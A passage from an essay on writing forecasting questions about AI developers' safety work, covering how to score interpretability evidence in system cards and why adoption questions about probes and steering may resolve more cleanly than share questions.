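Questions about shares have trouble passing the first test. Anthropic's 6% figure from July 2026 covered safety work as a whole, and the state laws don't require developers to disclose even an overall figure. Dean and Larsen's proposed disclosures would not give a breakdown by technique either.

If the figure existed, the foundation in the earlier example could use it directly. So could a company that suspects it spends unusually little on interpretability, although it would have to allow for its competitors using different labels.

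### Evidence from inside the model in system cards

*What percentage of the top-level safety claims in the developer's flagship system card will cite evidence from inside the model?*

| Point | Rule |
|---|---|
| Document | The system card, plus any risk report on which the card relies for its conclusions |
| Top-level claim | Each claim at the highest numbered level of the developer's safety argument. Without numbering, each conclusion in the summary about a separate risk |
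| Evidence from inside the model | A result that researchers obtained by reading or altering activations. Written reasoning is output and does not count |
| Hybrids | A behavioural test run with steering counts. The good behaviour of a model trained with a probe as judge does not, unless the card also reports what a probe found |
| Nothing disclosed | Without a system card, the question is void. A card with no such citations scores 0%. If a redaction hides the evidence for a claim, that claim counts as having no citation |

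Resolvers would need the rule about activations because companies also use "internal" to mean "in-house". An "internal evaluation" may be an ordinary set of test questions that the company's own staff ran.

The documents should exist, because the laws require large developers to summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. Illinois's machine-readable summaries should also make mentions of probes or features easier to find. But none of the laws requires companies to organise their safety argument into claims. If one resolver counts eight claims and another counts ten, and both find four with the right kind of evidence, their answers will be 50% and 40%.

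Companies could easily change the share by editing their cards. Suppose a card makes four claims, two of which cite evidence from inside the model. If the company splits one of those two into three narrower claims with the same citation, the share rises from 50% to 67%. The company could raise it to 100% by adding a sentence about an exploratory probe to every claim.

Moving resources might not change the score. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about Claude Opus 4.6's goals would already have scored 100%, so doubling the number of interpretability researchers could not have raised it. Half as many might still have produced enough work for the same citations. The techniques don't compete for citations, so the question mostly fails the second test.

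The answer could help a government agency or an audit firm decide whom to hire. If most claims cite evidence from activations, the agency or firm will need people who can judge that evidence. A rough figure is probably good enough for this purpose.

### Adoption questions

Of the three sample questions, the one about compute is the only clear measure of competition, and it is also the least likely to resolve. In many cases it would be better to ask a plain adoption question, which is about whether a company uses a tool for a stated job. Examples include:

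- Will Google state in 2028 that probes monitor a public version of Gemini for misuse?
- Will OpenAI's flagship system card in 2028 report an audit that used steering?
- Will Anthropic state in 2028 that it used a probe's score as a reward when training its flagship?

All the answers could be yes, and a yes to one would make a no to another more likely only if the techniques competed. Answering the questions doesn't require a total, so nobody has to decide whether preference training is safety work or product work. One sentence in a system card can settle each question.

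Hybrids are also easier to classify. A model trained by DPO, with a probe selecting the preferred answers, uses both techniques, so it can count as a yes in a question about either.

Adoption questions have their own weaknesses. A company that runs a probe on 1% of its traffic counts as an adopter, just like one that runs it on everything. Once every large developer uses a tool, asking about its adoption yields no new information. The question about probe coverage is an adoption question with a threshold added to address the first weakness.

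An adoption question can also test the idea in the original 2028 question that production alignment might shift away from preference optimisation:

*Will Anthropic, Google or OpenAI release a flagship in 2028 and state that it trained the model without preference optimisation?*

For a yes, the developer would have to rule out training on judgements of which outputs are better, whether from people, language models or probes, and silence would count as a no. A yes would be strong evidence that something had replaced preference optimisation at that company, though not necessarily interpretability. The answer could be no even if interpretability grew rapidly alongside preference training.

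A share question is worth the extra trouble when someone, such as a research director with 100 units of compute, has to divide a fixed total. Before asking for the percentage, question writers could ask whether any of the three companies will publish a breakdown of safety compute by technique that covers at least 90 days of 2028. That question has a clear answer even if the companies publish nothing. If the answer is yes, forecasters can predict the 2029 shares with a known set of labels and one real figure to start from.
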